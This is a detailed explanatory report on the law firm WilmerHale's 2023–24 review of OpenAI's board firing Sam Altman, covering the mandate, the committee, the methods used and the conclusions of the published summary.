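# WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's firing by the OpenAI board: mandate, method and conclusions

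## The firing and rehiring of Sam Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, with almost all the staff threatening to leave, the directors agreed to take him back, and most of those who had fired him gave up their seats. The agreement included a promise of an independent inquiry into what had happened. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose review ran from December 8, 2023 to March 8, 2024. On that last day, a committee of the board published a short summary of the findings.

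### The nonprofit and its directors

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. To raise capital, the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' returns. Microsoft became the largest investor and had pledged some $13 billion by late 2023.

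The nonprofit kept control of the business. Its directors also governed the subsidiary, and their job was to protect the mission regardless of returns. MacLellan (2023) pointed out in the Fortune article *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that this was unusual, because major investors normally sit on a private company's board, while OpenAI's investors had no power on its board.

A board of this kind oversees an organisation without managing it, and its main means of control is choosing the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described this customary arrangement to a jury in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, he testified that directors owe a nonprofit care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing that mission.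 This implies that they need not find misconduct first. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, which is a reason to discount his opinions on OpenAI's own conduct, but his general description of a board's job is more reliable. In the reported cross-examination, Microsoft's lawyer pressed him on his ignorance of AI technology and his inability to value OpenAI's intellectual property, but did not dispute that directors may replace a chief executive.

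OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was the company's president and chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

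The independent directors held only three of the board's six votes, so they could not remove Altman without a vote from a director inside the company. Sutskever, who had sent them memos about Altman's conduct, provided the fourth vote. In the summary, "prior Board" refers to the board that fired Altman.

### November 17 to 20

On the evening of November 16, the four directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. Few others knew. According to GeekWire, a technology news site whose reporters read more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. The directors told him at noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, and the public announcement followed immediately.

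In that announcement, OpenAI (2023) attributed the dismissal to a "deliberative review process" by the board. The directors had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. They said this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The charge was serious but narrower than many readers took it to be, since it concerned what Altman told the directors and did not mention investors or the public.

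Brockman lost his board seat the same day. The announcement said he would step down as chair but keep his job at the company, and it listed only Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as directors. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Brockman said the board had not involved him in the decision to fire Altman. "Based on today's news, I quit," he wrote to the staff that evening, in a message that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman* reproduced. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers also resigned.

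Employees received a partial clarification over the weekend in a statement that MacLellan quoted. It ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board". MacLellan attributed the statement to the company, whereas Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) attributed the denial of malfeasance to the board. The company's remaining executives were by then working to bring Altman back, so a denial from them would be weaker evidence of the directors' reasons than one from the directors.

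People close to the talks, speaking anonymously, described those reasons in similar terms. *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) cites one who described a slow erosion of trust and pointed to no serious wrongdoing. An unsigned account on the website Today in the Markets quotes another, who had direct knowledge of the negotiations, as describing "several instances of obfuscation". Neither gave a specific example. Investors and executives pressed the directors for details but got none, and one person who knew the board's position said that legal constraints limited what its members could disclose. Nadella testified at the 2026 trial that nobody had ever given him a specific explanation beyond the public statement.

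Talks about Altman's return began on Saturday, November 18. He went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Metz (2023) recounted in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that Murati had meanwhile moved to rehire him. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. In response, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

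That offer gave the staff somewhere to go. On the morning of Monday, November 20, more than 500 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they would quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By Tuesday evening, all but about 20 had signed. Sutskever was among the first. He wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the firing and had never meant to harm OpenAI, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner to negotiate without him. Microsoft took the prospect of a mass move seriously enough to estimate the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team, which Nadella later confirmed in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) would have been roughly $25 billion. Some investors also explored suing the board, although it was unclear on what grounds they could sue directors whose duty was to humanity.

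### The agreement of November 21 and the demand for an inquiry

Shear made the first public promise of an investigation. On November 20, his first day in the job, he wrote that the removal had been handled "very badly". Bonnell and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Microsoft hires Sam Altman, new OpenAI CEO vows to investigate his ouster* that he planned to hire an independent investigator to examine the events behind the firing and write a report within 30 days. Shear also wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement. He held the post for only about 72 hours, which left the investigation to others.

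OpenAI announced at about 10 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, November 21, that it had reached an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. The new initial board would consist of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board before Musk bought the company. Summers was a former US Treasury secretary. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner would leave the board, and Altman and Brockman would not regain their seats. The initial board would choose a larger one of up to nine members.

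The deal to reinstate Altman included an independent investigation. Several outlets reported this within a day or so, each citing unnamed sources, but they differed on how the investigation came about. The Philadelphia Inquirer's source said the inquiry announced earlier in the week, evidently Shear's, would continue. The Day's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board members* reported that the board "agreed to" an investigation of all aspects of recent events, including Altman's role. IoT World Today's *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO*, relying on The Verge, reported that Altman agreed to an investigation of his own conduct.

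These versions can all be true, since both sides to a settlement agree to its terms. Only Today in the Markets identifies who wanted the investigation. Citing two people with knowledge of the matter, it reports that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley negotiated jointly and "secured" both an independent investigation and assurances that Altman would not rejoin the board. The three had a motive, because they were losing the public argument and felt unable to explain themselves, and an outside inquiry might examine reasons for the firing that they could not publish.

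The investigation was therefore a term of the settlement, and the best available reporting credits the outgoing directors with obtaining it. None of these reports supports the stronger claim that they made it a condition and would have refused to sign without it. Axios, whose source knew the outgoing directors' thinking, instead identified their consolation as keeping one seat, since D'Angelo stayed on.

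Altman helped decide who would supervise the inquiry. On November 21 he discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in a thread that later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* takes its title from Scott's verdict on one candidate, Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. By evening Altman had proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor to handle the investigation into the firing. Smith was uneasy about Summers, whom he called "so mercurial", and warned Altman that his future would be in Summers's hands. Altman replied that he would accept this, given his conversations with Summers.

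Altman, whose conduct was in question, proposed the people who would oversee the inquiry and cleared them with the company's largest investor. These messages are not enough to conclude that he picked his own judges, because Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support their case, Nadella testified that the board was free to ignore his suggestions, and the outgoing directors had to accept every name. The third seat, which went to Summers, took particularly long to fill. Taylor had been among the prominent technology figures who supported Altman after the firing, according to Today in the Markets. None of this shows that Taylor or Summers prejudged the matter, but "independent" here could only mean that they had not been on the board when it fired Altman.

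### November 29 and the promised review

The reinstatement became official on Wednesday, November 29, when OpenAI published messages that Altman and Taylor had sent to the staff. Murati returned to her old post, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee "an independent review of recent events". Taylor instead wrote that the board would convene an independent committee to oversee the review.

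The promised review was an internal investigation, a common practice in American companies. An organisation hires a law firm to find out what happened inside it. The lawyers read documents, interview the people involved and report to the client, which then decides what to do and how much to publish. The full board may hand a sensitive matter to a special committee, a small group of directors, usually because other directors or the managers have a personal stake in it. The committee then instructs the lawyers and receives their findings in the board's place.

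The difference between the two messages matters because D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, had negotiated the terms of his return, and was now the only person to sit on both the old and new boards. Under the arrangement in Altman's message, D'Angelo would have helped to supervise an inquiry into his own decision. The board avoided this by appointing only Taylor and Summers to the committee, though D'Angelo kept his vote on the full board of three.

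## Who commissioned the review and what it was asked to examine

The agreement of November 21, 2023 provided for an investigation but did not settle who would supervise it or what it would cover. By December 8, OpenAI had said publicly who would supervise it. OpenAI gave its only detailed description of the scope on March 8, 2024, in the same announcement as the findings.

### A committee of two

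Platformer's late-November newsletter article *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* supports the view that the outgoing directors obtained the inquiry. Altman's side at first wanted every director to resign, but by holding out, the directors won both the investigation and a say in choosing the new members. Platformer also reported that the prior Board had talked to Taylor before the firing about becoming a director, so the outgoing directors already knew him as a candidate when Altman put his name forward on November 21.

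In their messages to staff on November 29, Altman and Taylor both presented the review as a way to stabilize OpenAI. Taylor listed the committee among the steps to "further stabilize the OpenAI organization". Altman looked forward to working closely with the directors on the review and their other tasks "so everyone can be confident in the stability of OpenAI". Toner (2023), announcing her resignation the same day, instead described "a full independent review to determine the best next steps". Her wording implies that important decisions still depended on the outcome, though neither Altman nor Taylor suggested that Altman's job depended on it.

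In a December 8 update, Taylor said that he and Summers were the committee's members. Both November messages had used the word "independent", but neither this update nor OpenAI's March 8 announcement did, which may be an accident of drafting. In practice, any claim to independence depended on Taylor and Summers, because they chose the lawyers and received the findings.

Taylor and Summers had both helped to end the crisis, and Altman thanked them by name in his message of November 29, among four people who had "put their lives on hold" to do so. Taylor (2023) wrote that day that he intended to step away once the board had finished its transitional tasks. Leaving would have given him less to fear from an unwelcome finding, but he stayed, and GeekWire still listed him as chair at the time of the 2026 trial. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the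 sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

### The choice of WilmerHale

According to Taylor's update, the committee interviewed "several leading law firms" before selecting Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin of WilmerHale. Taylor did not name the other firms, and the only reason he gave for choosing Sahni and Levin was their extensive experience.

Sahni and Levin were senior partners in the firm's New York office and belonged to its large investigations and crisis-response group, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). Sahni had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and was due to become the firm's managing partner in January 2024, during the review. His clients in 2023 included Caroline Ellison, a senior deputy to Sam Bankman-Fried. She cooperated with prosecutors in their fraud case against Bankman-Fried over the cryptocurrency exchange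 FTX. Bloomberg Law gave no comparable history for Levin.

WilmerHale was known for handling corporate and political crises for clients such as Meta and Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. Companies also hired it to investigate their own conduct, as the video-game maker Activision Blizzard did in 2021 when it faced accusations of sexual harassment. In December 2023 the firm faced a crisis of its own after coaching the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania for a congressional hearing on campus antisemitism, where their narrow, legalistic answers caused an outcry. Penn's president resigned within days. OpenAI announced three days after the hearing that it had chosen WilmerHale, and Bloomberg Law treated the assignment as a chance for the firm to recover. The firm therefore had reason both to look rigorous and to keep a prominent client happy.

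Bloomberg Law asked several outside lawyers what the review was for. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought that learning more about the firing would help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said the review felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. Jason de Bretteville, who advises boards, said such investigations generally look for compliance failures and prevent complaints that directors failed to act. None of the three claimed to know what the committee had told WilmerHale.

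Directors also have a legal reason to hire outside lawyers. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert if the corporation chose the expert with reasonable care. Interviewing several firms is an obvious way to show that care. A director who endorsed Altman's return after an outside review would be in a stronger legal position than one who endorsed it without any inquiry.

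### The scope of the mandate

According to the summary, the Special Committee retained WilmerHale on December 8 to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board on November 17 and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. Taylor's December update had described the subject only as "recent events". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) took this to mean the events that led to the firing. The more precise wording came out with the results, so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers received it at the start.

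WilmerHale's engagement letter does not appear to be public. Such a letter, the contract between a law firm and its client, would normally show who commissioned the review and what it was asked to examine. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Musk's lawsuit, lists five exhibits on the review, none of them an engagement letter. One exhibit consists of "resolutions to be adopted", but the order does not make clear whether these set up the inquiry or closed it.

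The published wording covers the prior Board's decision, the reasons for it and how the directors carried it out. It names only the prior Board's actions, and Altman's conduct is relevant as far as it helps explain them. Some November reporting had suggested a different emphasis, with Altman agreeing to an investigation of his own conduct.

It is therefore unclear how much of Altman's record the mandate includes. Anything the four directors relied on concerned the firing, however long ago it happened. Conduct they did not know about could not have motivated them, so a strict reader could exclude it. Such conduct might have included parts of his extensive outside investments, which, according to Platformer, teams of reporters were already investigating in late November.

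It is also unclear whether the mandate covered the staff revolt. The revolt was a consequence of the firing, and "concerning" could include consequences, though "recent events" would have covered it more naturally. The terms of the rehiring are harder to include, because the parties agreed to them four days after the events the mandate names. Yet the committee eventually recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. An inquiry into that settlement would have been awkward for Taylor and Summers, whose appointments were part of it. The mandate also does not mention OpenAI's unusual corporate structure, although Bloomberg Law had said that a key question was whether the firm would examine it.

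According to the summary, WilmerHale evaluated management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior Board, as well as "additional issues" that it identified during its work. Before the findings came out, *An OA update*, a forum post, predicted that the investigation would exonerate Altman and said that its scope had probably been narrow from the beginning. The summary counts against that claim about scope. The post relied on leaks about the dispute, whereas the summary describes the work itself, although in the client's words. But the summary does not identify any of the additional issues, so readers cannot tell whether they concerned Altman's honesty, his investments or something unrelated to him.

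Musk's lawyers raised a similar difficulty before the 2026 trial. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they accused OpenAI of planning to present a one-sided summary of the review while limiting scrutiny of its scope and independence. Musk had an interest in keeping the jury from hearing conclusions favourable to Altman, but outsiders cannot fully judge the review's scope without seeing WilmerHale's instructions or a list of the issues it examined.

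### The client and its powers

WilmerHale's client was the Special Committee, which retained the firm on behalf of OpenAI's board. The firm was not working for Altman, the directors who had fired him or the staff, though all of them had an interest in the result.

This arrangement came with attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court unless the client waives it. De Bretteville told Bloomberg Law that boards favour law firms for internal investigations partly for this reason, and that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. Park thought OpenAI might be an exception because regulators were already examining its partnership with Microsoft, and secrecy could suggest that it had something to hide. Bloomberg Law noted that it was unclear whether WilmerHale would write a report at all.

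The committee had considerable influence over the result without interfering in the lawyers' judgment. It chose the firm, gave it what the summary calls "the resources and authority necessary", heard several briefings on its progress and conclusions, and then decided what to tell the public. The summary is the committee's account of WilmerHale's findings, and the firm did not publish its own. Misstating the conclusions would have been risky for the committee because the lawyers knew what they had found. Leaving out information would have been much easier, and a client is normally free to do so.

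The committee's formal powers are less certain. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry, includes the bylaws the nonprofit adopted in January 2016. These let the board create a committee of one or more directors and give it most of the board's own powers, but only "to the extent provided in the resolution" that the board passes. Delaware's statute has the same rule. The bylaws also allow advisory committees, which can make recommendations but not decisions for the corporation. Without the resolution that created the Special Committee, it is impossible to say whether Taylor and Summers could have dismissed Altman on their own. The bylaws may also have changed by the time the committee was created, because the 2016 version capped the board at seven members and the November 2023 agreement provided for up to nine.

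The committee made a recommendation and left the decision to the full board. The board's vote added little protection against a mistake by the committee, because the committee's two members held two of the three votes until the board expanded in March 2024. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the directors present decides, so D'Angelo, the third director, could object to a recommendation but could not defeat it. Before the findings appeared, *An OA update* made the related point that nobody could stop the two from putting what they wanted in the report. Their majority would also have allowed them to act against Altman if they had concluded that he should go.

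### Altman's return to office

Altman had officially been chief executive again for nine days when the committee hired WilmerHale. The settlement kept him off the board, which was an important safeguard because it left him with no vote on the committee's recommendation and no authority as a director to instruct its lawyers. His promise to work "closely" with the directors on the review and their other tasks reads as a courtesy and does not show that he helped supervise the review.

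Altman did, however, run the company whose employees the lawyers needed to interview. Employees would be criticising their current boss, with no assurance that he would leave. That could discourage candour even if he did nothing to influence witnesses.

Altman's return also changed the decision that the review could inform. Before November 17, an inquiry would have helped the directors decide whether to dismiss him. By December, the new board could leave the settlement in place or dismiss him again, after nearly all the staff had threatened to quit over the first dismissal. Platformer had already asked what an investigation would have to find to justify his removal, especially to those employees. The staff's threat gave the new directors a strong reason to keep him, whether or not he had been candid. WilmerHale could have found serious fault with his dealings with the prior Board, and Taylor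 and Summers could still have judged a second firing too damaging to recommend.

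## How the review was carried out, December 2023 to March 2024

Almost everything known about WilmerHale's method comes from a few sentences in OpenAI's announcement of March 8, 2024. According to the announcement, which is again the client's account, the firm conducted "dozens of interviews", reviewed more than 30,000 documents, evaluated "various corporate actions" and briefed the Special Committee several times. Later testimony and a letter by Taylor and Summers add some detail about the interviews, but very little about the rest of the review.

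The work took 91 days, about three times as long as Shear had proposed in November. Even with the year-end holidays, that is enough time to question the main participants and read their messages, but it is tight for tracing a chief executive's dealings over several years, if the lawyers attempted that. The committee seems to have said nothing about their progress during the review.

In early March, The New York Times reported that the inquiry was nearly over. The board must have been well into its search for new members by then, because OpenAI announced three of them, along with Altman's return to the board, on the same day as the findings. The lawyers probably reached their conclusions during the same weeks that the board made its plans for Altman, though there is no evidence that either process sped up the other.

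### The witnesses

The committee said WilmerHale held "dozens" of interviews with members of the prior Board, OpenAI executives, advisors to the prior Board and "other pertinent witnesses". It didn't name the witnesses or give an exact number. "Dozens" literally means at least 24, but lawyers often interview an important witness more than once, so there may have been fewer than 24 witnesses.

Some of the interviewees can be identified. Questioned under oath in Musk's lawsuit on October 1, 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had given an interview and remembered that the committee had hired a law firm, though not which one (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist in 2024 that WilmerHale had also interviewed Toner and McCauley, who "provided ample input". The committee thanked "current and former Board members" for their cooperation, which almost certainly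 includes D'Angelo, since he was the only director at the time of the review who did not sit on the committee. WilmerHale therefore seems to have heard from all four directors who fired Altman, which is the best evidence of thoroughness available to outsiders.

OpenAI has not said whether the lawyers interviewed Altman. He belonged to two of the four groups, as a former director and as an executive, and the lawyers later faulted the prior Board for not giving him a chance to respond. It would have been strange to make that criticism without hearing from him themselves. How they questioned him matters more, because the charge against him was a lack of candour, and such charges often depend on conversations that were never written down. To test the charge, the lawyers would have had to put each director's account to Altman and decide whom to believe. The committee did not disclose whether they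 did so.

Sutskever's deposition also gives a rough idea of whom WilmerHale needed to interview. At the independent directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever whether he had checked the memo's claims with the people it mentioned. He had not spoken to the executives Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman. To his knowledge, no director had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom the memo cited as a witness. The memo also suggested talking to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had.

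Eddy wanted to show that the case against Altman rested on secondhand information, and Sutskever largely conceded this, calling such information "an invitation for further investigation". Her questioning also produced the names of six people whom a careful investigator would have wanted to interview, though it is unknown whether WilmerHale spoke to any of them. Together with the six members of the prior Board, Murati and Shear, they make a central group of 14, not counting any advisers, investors or former employees. If "dozens" meant two or three dozen interviews, WilmerHale could have interviewed all 14 and a modest number of others.

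When Eddy asked about the review, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been "too removed" from the process to judge its integrity. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had some reason to avoid criticising it. His answer is still plausible, because a witness sees only his own interview.

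### Cooperation and confidentiality

As a law firm conducting a private investigation, WilmerHale could not subpoena witnesses, and interviews in such investigations are normally not under oath. An employer can order its staff to cooperate and discipline those who refuse, but Toner and McCauley had left the board and could have declined to be interviewed.

The committee wrote that "many OpenAI employees" cooperated, along with current and former directors. It did not say how many employees the lawyers approached, how many refused, or whether any former employees took part. Former employees could have been useful witnesses because they no longer depended on Altman for their jobs.

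Lawyers in an American internal investigation usually begin an interview with the Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. They explain that they represent the client, not the witness, and that only the client can decide to disclose what the witness tells them. An employee cannot normally expect the lawyers to keep a statement from the client. However, Taylor and Summers, as the client, could have promised not to share witnesses' names and statements with Altman. They have not said publicly whether they did.

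When the review ended, OpenAI announced that it was creating a hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns anonymously. This suggests that staff had no comparable company channel during the review. WilmerHale may still have made private arrangements with individual witnesses, so the terms on which people spoke remain unknown.

### The documents and the "corporate actions"

Reviewing 30,000 documents over 13 weeks meant getting through about 460 per weekday, a manageable load for a small team of lawyers. The total is equivalent to about 39 documents for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, and a busy office worker can handle that many messages in a day. But most employees had nothing to do with the firing, and if the lawyers concentrated on 20 people, they had an average of 1,500 documents from each.

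In an inquiry like this, lawyers first choose whose accounts to copy, what period to cover and which words to search for. Software typically removes duplicates and sorts the rest, and people then read some or all of it. "Reviewed" can mean anything from reading a message closely to glancing at it and marking it irrelevant. The total number of documents also depends on how the lawyers count, since a long email exchange may be one document or twenty.

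A document count does not measure thoroughness, because a broad search for a common word can yield thousands of useless messages and a narrow search of the right accounts can find nearly everything important. The committee did not disclose whose accounts the lawyers searched, what dates the searches covered, how many documents the lawyers set aside unread, or whether they obtained messages from personal phones.

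Even a large search could have missed Sutskever's 52-page memo, which helped bring about Altman's firing. Sutskever feared a leak and sent it to the independent directors by disappearing email, so a search of OpenAI's mail system might not have found it. WilmerHale may well have obtained a copy anyway by asking for one, since Sutskever and the recipients all appear to have cooperated. Even then, the memo might have counted as only one document in the total.

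Sutskever also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman. Nearly two years later, Musk's lawyers still did not have it, although its existence was already public and they, unlike WilmerHale, could use the court's powers to demand documents. At the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer said that his side had a copy but that nobody had asked for it, which Musk's side disputed. The committee has not said whether WilmerHale read either memo.

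The remaining item, "various corporate actions", is the vaguest. Lawyers generally use the term for a company's formal steps, such as appointing an officer, approving a contract or passing a board resolution. The removal of Altman and Brockman from the board would be an obvious example. The phrase could also cover earlier decisions that the directors believed Altman had misrepresented to them, which would make it much more significant. The committee gave no examples and did not explain what standard the lawyers used to evaluate the actions, so the phrase shows only that they did more than collect documents and testimony.

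### The briefings

WilmerHale briefed the committee "several times on the progress and conclusions of the review". Progress briefings are normal, because a client needs to know about delays, costs and new issues. They also gave Taylor and Summers a chance to shape the work before it was finished, by asking the lawyers to look harder at one subject or to leave another alone. There is no evidence that they narrowed the inquiry, but outsiders cannot rule it out without dates or minutes of the briefings.

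It is also unclear who else heard from the lawyers. The full board acted on what OpenAI called "the record developed by WilmerHale". That could mean D'Angelo read interview notes, attended a briefing or relied on an account from his two colleagues. Taylor said the board "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier, so his agreement would be more informative if OpenAI had disclosed what he saw.

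### Whether WilmerHale wrote a report

Journalists covering the review in March 2024 assumed that it had produced a written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, a short digest of another outlet's story, said that the lawyers had "submitted their report" that day and that OpenAI had not published it. In February 2026, PYMNTS, relaying Reuters, also referred to a report that OpenAI had not made public. Neither article described the report or cited anyone who had seen it. "Report" can also mean whatever an investigator tells a client, so the journalists may not have known whether a written one existed.

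Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reported the opposite in April 2026, writing that the investigation "didn't end up producing a written report". It was summarising a New Yorker article and gave no source of its own. No public court record or statement by Taylor, Summers or WilmerHale appears to confirm the claim.

The indirect evidence favours Tech Brew's version, that the report was oral, but does not settle the matter. OpenAI listed the interviews, documents and briefings in its announcement but did not mention a written report, which would have been natural to cite as proof of a thorough review. The committee might, however, have kept quiet about a report to avoid demands for its release. The five exhibits on the review that the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed in March 2026 do not include a report either, but they came from a motion to exclude evidence,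 and OpenAI could have withheld a confidential report from Musk's lawyers.

If WilmerHale reported orally, it could still have produced written records. Lawyers normally take notes of interviews, and they may prepare slides or an outline for a briefing. But there would be no finished text setting out the firm's conclusions, the evidence for each and any remaining doubts.

Companies often prefer to hear sensitive findings in person because a written report can leak or end up in litigation. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about this by the end of the review, since Musk had first sued the company in late February 2024. Wanting that protection is legitimate, but without a written report the work is harder for anyone else to check later.

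Taylor also described the findings to reporters on a video call the day the committee published its summary. According to OODA Loop, he said that trust had broken down between the prior Board and "Sam and Greg", and that the review had concluded that the directors "acted in good faith". The published summary mentions a breakdown only with Altman and does not use the words "good faith". Taylor may have been paraphrasing, but a finding of good faith would have been valuable to the directors who had lost their seats. Without a written report, it is unclear whether WilmerHale made one.

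Even if OpenAI had kept a written report confidential, later directors could have consulted it, and the board could have released it if circumstances changed. With only an oral report, later directors would have to rely on the lawyers' notes and the memories of those who attended the briefings. After Summers resigned in 2025, Taylor was the only remaining director whom OpenAI had publicly identified as having heard the findings from WilmerHale.

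## What the March 2024 summary says

The summary is about 400 words long. Seven of its sentences, totaling 193 words, contain WilmerHale's findings, and the rest covers the mandate, the method and the Special Committee's response. Those seven sentences are the fullest account of the lawyers' conclusions that OpenAI gave the public. WilmerHale did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press. In their Reuters story, Tong and Tiwary (2024) presented the findings as the client's account and attributed a key quotation to OpenAI, "describing the law firm's findings".

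### The breakdown in trust

The first finding is that "a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman" led to the events of November 17. Further down, the committee again attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". It gave no incident or date, and it did not say who was to blame. On the day the summary was published, Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that it did not explain where the loss of trust came from or how it escalated into a dismissal.

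Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman, issued a more pointed joint statement that day, which O'Brien and Hadero quoted. They wished the new board well and said, as they had told the investigators, that no board should accept "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight". They did not name Altman, but it is hard to see why they would have raised deception with WilmerHale unless they were accusing him of it. So the lawyers very probably heard that accusation from at least two witnesses. The summary does not mention it, so readers cannot tell whether the lawyers believed it.

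### The accuracy of the November 17 statement

WilmerHale also concluded that the post announcing the firing "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". In other words, it found that the directors' stated reasons, chiefly that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them, were their real ones. That finding does not establish whether the reasons were sound.

OpenAI's November post attributed the dismissal to a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that the directors acted "without a full inquiry". These descriptions could both be true, since four directors can deliberate for weeks among themselves without interviewing the people involved. WilmerHale's finding that the post was accurate also covers only the decision and the reasons for it. Still, anyone who took the post's phrase to mean a formal investigation got the wrong impression. Gerut seems to have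 read it that way even in March, when she wrote that the firing had followed "a prior review that found Altman had lacked candor".

### What the directors expected

WilmerHale found that the directors believed the firing would "mitigate internal management challenges" and did not expect it to destabilize the company. The committee did not describe these challenges. The complaints in Sutskever's memo about how Altman treated his executives are an obvious candidate, but the summary does not link the two.

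The November post supports the second part of this finding. In it, the directors wrote that they anticipated "a seamless transition" under Murati, who already led the company's research, product and safety functions. This is weak evidence, because companies say the same about almost every change of leadership. The directors' plan for Brockman to report to the new chief executive is better evidence, since it makes sense only if they did not foresee that he would quit within hours.

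By this account, the directors had a legitimate aim but badly misjudged the consequences. The committee did not say whether WilmerHale thought they should have foreseen them.

### The concerns that did not drive the decision

According to the summary, the board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners.

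Several of these items match theories that had circulated since November. MacLellan reported at the time that one leading theory was that the directors feared Altman was commercialising the technology before adequate ethical guardrails were in place. Another was that they had acted to stop a dangerous AI system from getting loose. Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) interpreted Taylor's remarks about product safety as an attempt to dispel the second theory. Shear had already denied in November that a specific safety disagreement was behind the firing, but he had been in the job for less than a day, whereas WilmerHale had three months and access to the directors.

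Some of the coverage made the summary's list of concerns that did not lead to the dismissal broader than it is. Tong and Tiwary wrote that the dismissal did not result from concerns about finances, product safety "or other issues", but the summary contains no such catch-all. In particular, the list does not include what Altman told the directors, which was the subject of their public charge against him.

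OpenAI's employees had received a similar denial the day after the firing, in a message from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) published the full text. Lightcap wrote that he and his colleagues had held "multiple conversations with the board" to understand its reasons, so he was passing on what he had gathered from the directors. He also told staff that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that he shared their concerns about the process.

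Lightcap's message and the summary agree that safety, security and finances were not the cause. They differ in three other respects:

- **Wrongdoing.** Lightcap said "definitively" that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance". The summary does not use that word, and it contains no general statement that Altman did nothing wrong.
- **Other exclusions.** Lightcap also ruled out the company's privacy and business practices. The summary instead adds the pace of development and the company's statements to outsiders.
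- **The cause.** Lightcap blamed a "breakdown in communication", which can happen by accident. WilmerHale found a loss of trust, which is more serious because it means that at least one side had stopped relying on the other.

Lightcap's message, written after one day of conversations, cleared Altman more broadly than the summary of the three-month review did. Lightcap may have wanted to calm the staff, and in November he could not have known everything the lawyers later read.

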